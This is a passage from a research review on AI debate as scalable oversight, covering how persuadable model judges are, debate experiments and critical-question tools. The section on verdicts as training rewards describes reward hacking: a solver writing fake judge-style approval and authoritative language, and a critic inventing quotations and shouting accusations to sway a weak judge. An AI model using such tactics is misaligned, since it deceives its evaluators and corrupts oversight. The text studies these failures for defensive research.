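The average across all ten fallacies rose with model size, from roughly 60% to 70% and then 77%, but size hardly helped against equivocation, in which a word changes meaning partway through the argument. Other models had different weaknesses. On one set of questions, GPT-4 withstood only 39% of the fallacious appeals to authority, compared with 71% to 79% on the other three sets. Prompting it to reason step by step on that set raised its resistance to most fallacies by 7 to 13 points but slightly lowered its resistance to appeals to authority.

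Some of these failures may be caused by invented facts rather than by the fallacies. LoFa's arguments could include such facts, and a model that can't look them up might accept them. Testing the bare claim first doesn't rule this out. A better control would present the same invented facts in an argument without the fallacy.

### When resistance is only stubbornness

All the arguments in LoFa support wrong answers, so a model that ignored every argument would score 100%. Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025) showed in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* that training can produce a model close to this. They gave the smallest Llama 3.1 model misleading arguments when its first answer was right and corrective arguments when its first answer was wrong. Both sets used the same techniques, including evidence, logic and expert endorsement. They then trained one version only to resist misleading arguments, and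 another to also accept corrections. The table's last column is the share of wrong answers corrected minus the share of right answers abandoned.

| Questions and training | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, no extra training | 94.16% | 71.65% | −22.51 |
| Safety, resistance only | 0.67% | 1.22% | 0.55 |
| Safety, both kinds | 13.98% | 70.33% | 56.35 |
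| Knowledge, no extra training | 96.65% | 98.74% | 2.09 |
| Knowledge, resistance only | 6.57% | 14.35% | 7.78 |
| Knowledge, both kinds | 73.54% | 89.44% | 15.90 |

On safety questions, the version trained only to resist persuasion almost never changed its answer, whether the argument led towards the truth or towards error. It would still rank first on a test of resistance. Training on both kinds of argument worked much better on safety questions than on general knowledge, where the model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its right answers.

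The last column measures only whether persuasion leads a model to the right verdict, not whether the model can tell sound arguments from faulty ones. It compares arguments for true answers with arguments for false ones, so a model gets credit for accepting a poor argument if the answer happens to be right.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, found the same conflict in a wider range of models. They told 23 models with downloadable weights that several other models all agreed on a different answer. They measured resistance as the share of right answers a model kept when the others were wrong, and receptivity as the share of wrong answers it corrected when the others were right. On a broad multiple-choice test, the strongest published method for reducing conformity raised resistance by 7.9 points and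 lowered receptivity by 15.3. The researchers' own instruction, to decide on the merits and change an answer only for a reason the model could name, raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

Only reasoning before answering improved both resistance and receptivity, and only in subjects such as mathematics, where the models could often work out the answer themselves. In those subjects, it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. In subjects that depend on recall, it made no clear difference to either. Hussain and Nielbo explain that a model that can rely only on what other models say can't tell a confident right answer from a confident wrong one, so telling it to be firmer makes it reject both.

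Their experiment tested peer pressure, not fallacies, but the explanation plausibly also applies to a debate judge who is told to be wary of experts and cannot independently check them.

### Two advocates before one judge

Tests with a single persuader may also give a misleading picture of how a model would judge a debate. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, had models decide 15 legal cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. They tested 20 set-ups, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each judge read one argument for each party, each written by a different model. Every advocate argued both sides of the cases at random, so a judge unaffected by the quality of advocacy should let each advocate win about half the time. The stronger advocates won 58% to 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge.

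By this measure, the small model GPT-5-nano, set to minimal reasoning, was the hardest to persuade. But when Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties in a set of cases, 58% of its verdicts changed, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Tossing a coin for each verdict would change about 50%. After reading a single argument against its initial verdict, GPT-5-nano changed that verdict 82% of the time, compared with 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro at its higher reasoning setting. Gemini's own assessment of each case probably limited the advocates' influence, whereas GPT-5-nano seems to have been unable to tell which argument was better, so neither advocate gained much from arguing well.

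The form of the conversation matters too. With its larger reasoning allowance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases when it read only the opposing argument, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its earlier verdict. LoFa also challenges a model on an answer it has already given, so it may partly measure deference to the user. That is less of a problem for a judge who hears two opposing sides and hasn't yet given an answer.

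The legal cases have no agreed right answer, so this experiment has the same limitation as LOGICOM. It also can't show that the more persuasive advocates had the sounder arguments. Two law graduates who compared 180 pairs of arguments agreed on which was better in only 100. Neither ranked GPT-4o last among the four advocates, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive.

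## How accurate judges are over whole debates, and when debate helps them

To measure judges' accuracy, researchers need questions with known answers that the judge can't easily settle alone. Early experiments hid the evidence from the judge. Later ones mostly showed the judge everything and relied on the debaters being more capable than the judge. Debate has helped more reliably when the evidence was hidden.

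### Hidden stories and verified quotations

The debaters in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* were people, most of them from New York University's debate team. They argued about science fiction stories that they could read and the judge could not. Each speech could include up to 250 characters quoted from the story, and the software highlighted the quotes so the judge knew they were exact. A round revealed at most 1.8% of an average story.

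A verified quotation shows that the quoted words appear in the source. In the drug A debate, a verified extract from the toxicologist's report could show whether she called the drug harmless to the liver or only safe enough to sell. It wouldn't show what she wrote in the next paragraph, so the judge depends on the opposing debater to quote that.

Judges in this experiment were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies, in which a single adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time. In 52% of the errors in consultancy, the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. In 46% of the errors in debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or quotation. The judges also contributed to the errors in debate. In a third of them, the judge stopped after one round or immediately after changing their mind, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final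 line of reasoning.

A judge who gave the correct answer a probability p scored log₂(p). Someone who was 80% sure therefore lost 0.32 points if right and 2.32 if wrong, which rewarded honest reports of doubt. Each extra round lowered the score by 0.05 points. This gave judges a reason to stop early, so the experiment tested judges with limited patience, as a real supervisor would have.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. Khan and colleagues (2024) then found that debate between language models did help, again with hidden stories and verified quotations. After debates, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% for judges who answered without help. But Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, point out that debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read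 the story too. Some of the benefit therefore came from finding the right passage, which may not make a judge any better at weighing arguments.

In 2024, a Google DeepMind team led by Zachary Kenton extended the tests to mathematics, code and logic, with weak models judging strong ones. When nothing was hidden from the judges, debate's gains over consultancy were smaller, and judges weren't consistently more accurate with debate than when they answered alone.

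### Judges who already have an opinion

Many people already have opinions about drugs or vaccines, as they don't about an obscure short story. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it. These participants judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which had access to reference sources, played the debaters and the consultant, and the judges could ask questions over three rounds.

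Judges assessed 70.1% of the COVID-19 claims correctly after debates, up from 63.2% beforehand, and 60.0% after consultancies, down from 61.4%. Debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 percentage points among judges with mainstream views and 4.7 among sceptics, though the latter difference was not statistically significant. The final version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human judgments of claims about climate change and puts debate's overall lead at 4 to 10%, depending on the subject.

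Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose topics on which people's opinions are weaker, such as supersonic aircraft and quantum computers. A participant might have to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or lost interest after exploratory research. Participants picked a statement, read three rounds of argument between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and picked again.

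The experiments produced 507 human judgments, but the main result comes from 92 participants. They were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, a statistically significant gain. Another 80 people, who talked to a consultant, went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The two groups started about ten points apart, and the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be chance in samples of this size. Data on who changed their minds are stronger evidence than the final scores.

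The published counts from both experiments let us compare how many wrong answers the judges corrected with how many right ones they gave up.

| Judges and method | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, debate | 43% | 13% | 30 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges, consultancy | 42% | 36% | 6 |
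| Carro and colleagues, debate | 35% | 11% | 25 |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 41% | 44% | −3 |

Consultants corrected about as many wrong answers as debates did, but they also talked far more judges out of right ones. In these experiments, then, having an opponent mainly kept judges from abandoning right answers, without making them much less likely to correct wrong ones.

Consultancy also made people more confident. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale while accuracy fell slightly. Rahman and colleagues scored their judges' confidence with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, where lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, which is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time.

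These comparisons favor debate in one respect. The researchers made the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. A fairer baseline would let the consultant argue for the answer it rates most likely to be correct. If that answer were usually correct, the consultant would mislead judges less often.

### Several judges instead of one

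Carro and colleagues also asked whether groups judge better than individuals. They sorted people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counted their votes. The majority vote was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% afterwards. Weighting each vote by the person's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. One person who is 95% confident can then outvote two who are 40% and 45% confident.

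The individual members improved by 13 points and the groups by 19. Arithmetic explains most of the difference. If three people judge independently, the majority is right about 43% of the time when each has a 45% chance of being right, and about 62% of the time when each has a 58% chance. Voting amplifies whichever way the members lean, so it helps only once the debate has given most of them a better than 50% chance of being right.

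Voting also helps only if the judges make different mistakes. If three people all take the skin specialist for an authority on livers, their vote will be wrong too. The researchers formed these groups afterwards from people who had taken part in three separate conditions, so nobody has yet recruited a panel to vote this way.

After a debate, judges were right more often when they were more confident. In a pool of human judgments, 61.3% were right overall, compared with 75.0% of the 28% made with a confidence of at least 85. A designer could use only the confident judgments as training signals, but that would mean discarding most of the pool.

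Discussion didn't make groups of people more accurate. Groups of two to four who discussed the debate for several minutes were right 63.0% of the time beforehand and 62.2% afterward. Panels of language models did worse when they had to reach a consensus. The accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to start from opposing beliefs, fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Copies in the minority tended to give in to the majority, whether or not the majority was right. Seven-member panels drawn from different models improved from 58.3% to 64.3%, but their members also had different invented personalities, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

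### Language models as single judges

Individual models gained less from debate than people did. In the same experiments, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, no better than guessing. Several other models hardly changed.

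One reason is that the larger models already knew most of the answers. A debate can't add much for a judge that starts at 85% accuracy, and an eloquent case for the false statement can mislead it. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information it lacks. Their human judges lacked a lot of relevant information, as did the model judges in the hidden-story experiments.

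The researchers also tried to create ignorant model judges by instructing them to hold a false general belief, such as that nobody has ever built a supersonic aircraft. Claude Sonnet 4, given such a belief, picked the right statement 13% of the time before the debate and 8% after it. This result is hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to revise that view if it encountered strong reasons to. A model might follow the first instruction without weighing the debate at all.

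Rahman and colleagues had better results with a similar technique. Model judges given invented human backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate after debates on COVID-19, compared with 69.8% for the same kind of judge without them. The two teams used different models and subjects, and nobody has yet explained why their results differ.

### A critic that may agree

Elasky and colleagues set out to find when a critic helps. The critic read a proposer's answer, decided whether it was correct, and argued for that opinion before the judge ruled on the answer. In the comparison condition, the proposer argued alone for the answer it had chosen, so it was never assigned a false answer to defend.

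Nothing was hidden from the judges, and each judge was a weaker model than the debaters. The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which require working out the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. Solutions were checked against tests or answer keys.

The researchers scored judges by macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for the labels "correct" and "incorrect". A label's F1 combines the share of answers given the label that deserved it with the share of answers deserving the label that received it. A judge that always agrees with the proposer gets a low macro-F1, even when most proposed answers are right. If 70% of them are right, for example, this judge's accuracy is 70%, but its macro-F1 is only 0.41 because it never identifies a wrong answer.

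The table shows how many percentage points the score changed when debate replaced consultancy. It also shows how often the judge did its own checking, based on a review of transcripts in which the judge reached the right verdict.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
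| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate clearly helped in three pairings and made no detectable difference in the other two. The gain for the larger Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt but remained significant.

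Where debate helped, the share of wrong answers that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right answers they rejected stayed about the same. For training, approving fewer wrong answers is more useful than rejecting fewer right ones, because approving a wrong answer rewards the faulty reasoning behind it. A proposer arguing alone had made its judge more likely to agree, however good or bad the answer was. Adding a second consultant on the programming problems did not produce the same benefit, so the critic's independent opinion mattered more than the extra computation.

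Elasky and colleagues first looked at whether the gap between solving problems and checking answers could explain when debate helps. Every debater model was better at recognising correct answers than at producing them, solving 60% to 74% of problems but classifying 76% to 91% of answers correctly. But this was equally true of the two pairings in which debate failed.

The critic classified answers better than the judge did alone only in the successful pairings. Qwen3.5-35B solves 65% of the programming problems and its judge, Qwen3-4B, only 52%, but the two were less than one point apart at telling right answers from wrong. The gpt-oss critic was slightly worse at this than its judge.

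In the successful pairings, judges checked the critic's claims, for example by working through an input on which the program supposedly failed. The gpt-oss judge mostly stopped making such checks when a critic was present. Instead, it summarised what each side had said and ruled on that basis.

### When to rely on an interested expert

A judge who knows less than an expert critic has to decide whether to check the critic's claims or take them on trust. Suppose the judge working alone classifies 70% of answers correctly and the critic classifies 85% correctly. A judge who always adopts the critic's opinion will also reach 85%. But if the critic is right only 70% of the time, adopting its opinion won't improve the judge's accuracy, however careful and confident the critic sounds.

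This arithmetic fits the two failures. Once the gpt-oss judge could read a critic, it did much less of its own checking and relied on the critic instead, but its score barely changed because the critic was about as good as the judge.

The arithmetic also gives reason to doubt that the judge must check what the critic says, because a judge who blindly trusted a better critic should improve too. In the successful pairings, judges who had heard the critic scored within three points of it, as they would if they had simply copied it. The transcript review suggests that they did more than copy, but for the programming tasks it covered only about 20 transcripts for each type of outcome. Both favourable conditions were present in all three successes and absent in both failures, so the five pairings don't show what happens when a judge takes the word of a much better critic, or carefully checks one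 that is no better than itself. Elasky and colleagues treat their rule as a hypothesis and note that the successful pairings used the most capable models.

Checking matters more when the critic has something to gain. The critics in this experiment could agree with the proposer, so their objections were evidence that an answer was wrong. If a critic objects to 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, an objection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by eight. A critic trained to win against the proposer has reason to object every time. If it does, its objections don't change the odds, and a judge who adopts its opinion will reject every answer.

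Such a critic can still be useful if it says something the judge can test. The judge has to take "this program is unreliable" on trust, but can check "given the input 7, this program prints 3 when it should print 4" by tracing the program. This works whatever the critic's motive, and even if the judge would never have found that input alone. In the drug A debate, a non-expert would likewise have to trust the claim that "the trials were badly run", but could look up the claim that "the trials lasted two weeks, as the first page of the report states". Asking Walton's question about the evidence behind an expert's opinion encourages replies that can be checked.

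Checks can also fail. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the human as a fallible checker of a model's claims. Its guarantees depend on how often a check lets a false claim through and how often the person carries it out incorrectly. Suppose a check misses 10% of false claims when done properly, the person does it incorrectly 20% of the time, and an incorrect check always passes the claim. Then 28% of false claims get through. A non-expert who confirms that the trials lasted two years, without knowing that they must also have included liver tests, has done a check that can let a false claim through.

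A format could be designed to give judges more claims they can check. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the advisers work together to reduce their disagreement to simpler points that the judge can verify, instead of competing to persuade. The method raised judges' accuracy by 12.9% on average, and by up to 27.5% in some conditions. The advisers must cooperate, which a system whose goal is to get a false answer accepted has no reason to do.

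Rebuttals added almost nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. Where debate helped, judges who saw only the answer and the critic's opening opinion gave the same verdict as judges of the full exchange in 94% to 99% of cases. It makes sense that rebuttals add little when the judge can test the critic's claim directly. They may matter more in the case of the toxicologist, whose field and reading the judge can learn about only from the rest of the exchange.

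### Verdicts as training rewards

All the experiments described so far tested whether debate helps a judge when the debaters haven't been trained against that judge. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters against the judge in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which one model's ratings serve as another's reward. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting the rater's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

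The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its solutions and never changed during training. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic and wrote a short critique before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. For example, if six of the eight votes called the final answer correct, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. The researchers used the true answers only for measurement.

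In the baseline, reward kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. The solver had learned to write commentary in the judge's voice saying that the solution was right. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions included such commentary. The solver also learned to use authoritative language and to call awkward problems flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Irving and Askell had warned of this danger in 2019.

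With a critic present, these tricks did not come to dominate, and the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, against 72.6% for the baseline, and stayed near its peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the baseline and that result. The two-point gain is modest. The stability matters more, because a developer who doesn't have the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

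Part of that stability may come from slower training. The researchers trained the debaters with a learning rate four times lower, and used only half of each batch of examples to train the solver. This would delay hacking as well as progress, but it would not so easily explain the higher peak.

The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing, but it also learned to quibble about the wording of problems. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was right, but by the end it rarely did, even when instructed to confirm correct solutions. The fact that it objected was therefore much weaker evidence of an error, and the judge had to examine the content of its objections. The standard judge did this by working through the solution and the critique step by step.

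The researchers also tested a weaker judge, which they stopped from reasoning before it answered and limited to fewer than fifty words. The critic then began to bluff. It invented quotations from the solution, falsely accused the solver of misreading the problem, and wrote its accusations in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. A verified-quotation rule like the one in the short-story debates would have blocked the invented quotations. The team instead let the solver reply, which improved the judge's verdicts and brought the solver's accuracy almost up to the level it had reached with the standard judge. So rebuttals can help when the judge can't check much alone, although the solver's replies also used capitals and accusations.

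Debate worked only with limits on length. In early trials without them, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will exploit its judge unless designers restrict it. Wells and colleagues (2026) saw this happen when they trained debaters on easier mathematics. The solver's accuracy rose, but its critic learned to win with spurious objections.

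In another experiment, the team rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether by attacking the solution or endorsing it. The critic learned slowly, but the same model learned to classify solutions accurately when it was trained only to label them right or wrong. The model could tell which solutions were right but had difficulty convincing the judge.

### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

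The judge in this training experiment ruled only on whether the final answer was correct. A solver could reach the correct answer through a faulty derivation and should still be rewarded. If the judge spotted the fault, it had to solve the problem itself to learn whether the answer was right. A correct verdict could therefore mean that the judge followed a sound argument, ignored a faulty one, or failed to notice the fault.

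The same uncertainty affects every accuracy figure in this section. A judge may already know the answer, as Claude Sonnet 4 often did, or may reject the skin specialist for being long-winded. In the short-story debates, the researchers analysed why judges erred. Researchers rarely analyse correct verdicts in the same way, though the transcript review by Elasky and colleagues is a partial exception.

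Rating the arguments directly doesn't solve the problem, because the higher-rated arguments may not be the more persuasive ones. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) gave four language models 145 questions of opinion, mostly moral dilemmas, and recorded which side each model consistently took. The models then argued both sides, and won more often when they defended the side they had said they believed. But a rater comparing pairs of arguments by the same model gave higher marks for quality to those that went against the model's belief, especially for clarity and relevance.

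Different AI models did the judging and the rating, so the result may simply reflect differences in what those models favor. None of the questions had a right answer, so the result also can't show that either set of arguments was sounder. It is still a reason to be cautious about training debaters on ratings of argument quality, since a model might earn its highest ratings when arguing for the side it doesn't believe.

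A judge can reach the right verdict in most debates without being able to tell a sound appeal to an expert from a faulty one. Suppose a judge hears 100 debates about drugs. The side with the true answer always cites a qualified toxicologist. The other side cites someone unqualified in 60 debates and nobody in the other 40. The judge trusts all cited experts equally and has no other evidence. It gets the 40 one-sided debates right and about half of the other 60 by guessing, for a total of about 70 correct verdicts.

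That is almost exactly the accuracy of the human judges in the COVID-19 debates. Nothing suggests that those people reasoned so crudely, but their score alone can't rule it out. This judge can't tell qualified experts from unqualified ones. If debaters are trained to win its verdicts, the side with the false answer will learn to cite somebody every time, and the judge will be right only about half the time.

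## Whether critical questions and other aids improve judging

Walton's critical questions could help a judge who trusts every cited expert equally to tell the qualified ones from the unqualified. The judge would have to follow the same steps each time, identifying the argument's scheme, asking the scheme's questions, checking which ones the debate has answered, and then weighing the argument.

### The toxicologist's endorsement, step by step

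In the drug A debate, the defender says, "The regulator's toxicologist calls it safe." The judge recognises an argument from expert opinion and goes through its six critical questions. The toxicologist's post at the regulator is some evidence of general competence. But the critic has shown that she specialises in skin reactions, so the defender fails the question about her field. Nobody has quoted her or said what evidence she read, so the defender still has to answer those two questions. Nobody has offered evidence that she is dishonest or that other experts disagree, so those two questions don't count against her. The judge then gives the endorsement little weight.

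The routine can fail at several points. The judge may pick the wrong scheme and treat the toxicologist as a source in a position to know. The questions for that scheme are whether she is in such a position, is honest, and said what the defender reports. As a regulator's employee with access to the trial files, she appears to pass, and none of the questions prompts the judge to ask which organ she studies. A judge who picks the right scheme may still ask something irrelevant, such as how long she has worked there, and the debaters will use up their short speeches answering it. Or the judge may ask about her field and believe the defender's false reply that she specialises in livers, and so give her endorsement as much weight as a real liver specialist's.

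### Naming the scheme and answering its questions

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025), in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, automated the routine with two models. One classifies an argument by scheme, and the other answers yes or no to each of that scheme's critical questions. For training and testing, they had an OpenAI model write short arguments on 100 topics using 20 of Walton's schemes. Experts kept the 3,566 arguments that matched their assigned scheme, topic and side.

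RoBERTa, the small model from the 2023 tests, had a macro-F1 of 99.2 out of 100 when identifying the schemes of these textbook-like arguments. On arguments from real broadcast debates, it scored only 1.0 on the same scale. After the researchers merged the 20 schemes into eight groups and trained the model further on 187 real arguments, it reached 44.8. Real speakers leave out the premises that identify a scheme. One speaker argued only that past successes had to be embedded, so there was still work to do. The experts classed this as an argument from waste, which holds that stopping now would throw away earlier effort. A current model would probably do better than RoBERTa, but debaters with little space also leave premises unstated.

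For the second stage, experts answered 4,687 critical questions about 1,794 of the arguments and noted their evidence. Their agreement was only 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so the "correct" answers are themselves uncertain. Given the experts' evidence, a trained RoBERTa scored 73.9 and GPT-4 scored 62.5. GPT-4 had flagged too many arguments when it had to name fallacies, but here it erred towards acceptance, answering "yes" to 53.3% of the questions whose correct answer was "no". A judge with the same tendency would often wrongly accept the skin specialist as an expert on livers.

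Analogies were especially hard. Even with the evidence, RoBERTa gave more wrong answers than right ones when asked whether differences between two cases undermine the comparison, or whether another similar case supports the opposite conclusion. The exchange about drugs B and C depended on those two questions.

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence treat an argument as potential misinformation if any of its critical questions lacks a good answer. In their example, someone argues that gun owners, like drivers, should have to be trained. They count this argument as suspect because owning a gun differs significantly from driving a car. But a critic would still have to explain why the difference makes training less necessary.

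The rule also flags too many sound arguments when most of the answers are right. Suppose a model answers each question correctly 75% of the time, about as well as RoBERTa did, and its errors are independent. An expert endorsement that should pass all six questions would pass only 0.75⁶, or 18%, of the time. One that should fail only the question about the expert's field would pass 6% of the time, so discrimination would be 0.12. If the model asked only about the field, the two endorsements would pass 75% and 25% of the time, for a discrimination of 0.50. A longer list can catch more kinds of fault, but if a single unfavorable answer is enough for rejection, each added question also makes the model more likely to reject a sound argument.

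### Choosing which questions to ask

A judge could shorten the list by asking only the questions that matter in the case. *Critical Questions Generation* (2024) proposed that language models write such questions for people to consider, instead of answering questions or classifying claims themselves.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025) built a test of this task in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*. They collected 220 passages from sources such as US election debates, a BBC discussion programme and online comments on airline policy. They produced 4,976 questions about the passages, partly from Walton's templates and partly with a language model. Journalists and fact-checkers labelled 61% of the questions useful, meaning that the answer could challenge an argument in the passage. They labelled 23% reasonable but unlikely to challenge an argument, and 16% invalid, for example because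 they were too general or introduced something the passage never mentioned.

Eleven models each wrote three questions for each of 34 test passages. Averaged over three scoring methods, 57% of the questions from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful, compared with 42% from the worst. These figures are probably too low, because the scoring counted a question as not useful if it matched none of the labelled questions. The models are also old by now. Half of the questions from two Qwen models followed one of two templates, such as asking what evidence the speaker provides for a claim. Asking that in the drug A debate could reveal that the toxicologist read only a summary, but not that she specializes in skin.

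Models were much worse at recognising useful questions. When three models labelled questions directly, their agreement with people never exceeded 0.1, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The winners of a 2025 competition on the same task had a similar problem. Their main system, described in *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025), used one small model to write eight questions about a passage and another to choose three. The team submitted three entries with different combinations of models, and the best scored 67.6% after the organisers had labelled questions by hand. In the team's own tests, 59.3% of the chosen questions were useful, compared with 55.9% for a random choice and 93.5% for a perfect one. The eight questions therefore usually included three useful ones, but the second model achieved less than a tenth of the possible gain over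 random choice.

Favero and colleagues also tested whether it helps to tell the models which schemes a passage uses. On 79 passages, 56.5% of the chosen questions were useful with this information and 57.7% without it. Pooling questions written both ways raised the figure to 62.4%. The differences are small for a test of this size, but they suggest using Walton's lists to supplement a judge's own questions. The lists cover conditions that a reader might overlook, while unguided questions can address what is peculiar to the passage.

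### Scoring how well an argument stands up

In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) applied critical questions to moral reasoning. Nine models each gave verdicts on 200 dilemmas that have no agreed answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the scheme behind each argument and rewrote that scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma. The model that had made the argument then answered them. Claude and GPT-5.4 scored each defence on whether its claims were acceptable, relevant, and sufficient to support the conclusion.

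Both scorers assessed 3,389 defences and agreed 89.6% of the time on whether a defence had failed on at least one measure. Much of that agreement would be expected by chance, because they recorded a failure in only 18.2% of their assessments, and two scorers who each flagged that share at random would agree about 70% of the time. Failure rates ranged from 1.0% for GPT-5.4 to 54.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with Llama 3.3 at 50.6%.

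Hardly any answers were irrelevant, so a judge who checks only whether a debater has responded to a question will learn little. Most answers that failed gave insufficient grounds. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but hedged more, using modal verbs such as "might" about 50% more often. Models contradicted themselves or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of cases.

Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure whether a model was right to qualify its claim. A defender who admits that the toxicologist might have missed rare injuries could lose marks for saying something true. If such scores became a training reward, debaters would have a reason to sound certain. The scorers also judged each defence against the text of the dilemma. They would need outside evidence, or an opponent who supplied it, to catch a false claim about the toxicologist's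 field.

### Teaching people about fallacies

People can learn to ask critical questions themselves, but a test of any course should measure how students judge sound arguments as well as faulty ones. Suppose a course raises the share of faulty arguments that students flag from 60% to 80%, and the share of sound arguments they flag from 20% to 40%. Discrimination, the difference between the two shares, stays at 0.40, so the course has only made the students more suspicious.

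Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies*, built LFTutor, an AI tutor that uses Socratic questioning, which exposes flaws by asking learners for their reasons. If a learner thinks a candidate is unfit for office because of scandals involving the candidate's friend, the tutor may ask for examples of how the friend harmed the candidate's work. It first asks for missing evidence, then challenges unstated assumptions, and refutes the argument only once it is complete. Twenty people debated with both LFTutor and an ordinary chatbot, and on average rated LFTutor 4.15 out of 5 for helpfulness and the chatbot 3.35.

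Those ratings don't show whether anyone became a better judge. Every text in the lessons contained a fallacy, and Shi and colleagues counted a dialogue as a success when the tutor held its position. With simulated students, LFTutor did so in 87.9% of dialogues and the ordinary chatbot in 8.7%. The same behavior would be a fault if the learner were correctly defending a sound argument.

Hruschka and Appel (2023), in *Learning about informal fallacies and the detection of fake news*, tested 116 participants a week after giving them half an hour of reading on either informal fallacies or fake news. The fallacy group was better at identifying fallacious arguments. The two groups were equally good at telling real news from fake, but without an untrained group for comparison, it is unclear whether both lessons helped or neither did. Multiple-choice exercises like the one in *Improving Critical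 Thinking Skills* (2022), where learners mark which fallacy, "if any", someone has committed, can also measure how often learners see a fallacy where there is none, provided that some scenarios contain no fallacy.

Teaching the conditions along with the names may help. *Critical Thinking Classes Can Reduce Common Biases* (Bishop et al., 2026) reports a field experiment with classes on five rules of reasoning. One rule is not to infer a cause from correlations without additional assumptions or evidence. A student who remembers the whole rule knows what could make such an inference acceptable. The classes reduced biases, with effects lasting at least 16 months. Shorter lessons can have disappointing results. *Can video lectures on enthymemes improve adult learners' critical thinking* (2024), which tested lectures on arguments with unstated premises, describes its own material as "a kind of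 counterexample of what should be done".

None of these results settles Hitchcock's worry that students come to see fallacies where there are none. The closest evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, whose volunteers did well at checking both sound and faulty arguments when given the relevant critical question. But nobody did the same task without the questions, so the volunteers might have done as well unaided.

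### Checklists for professional judges

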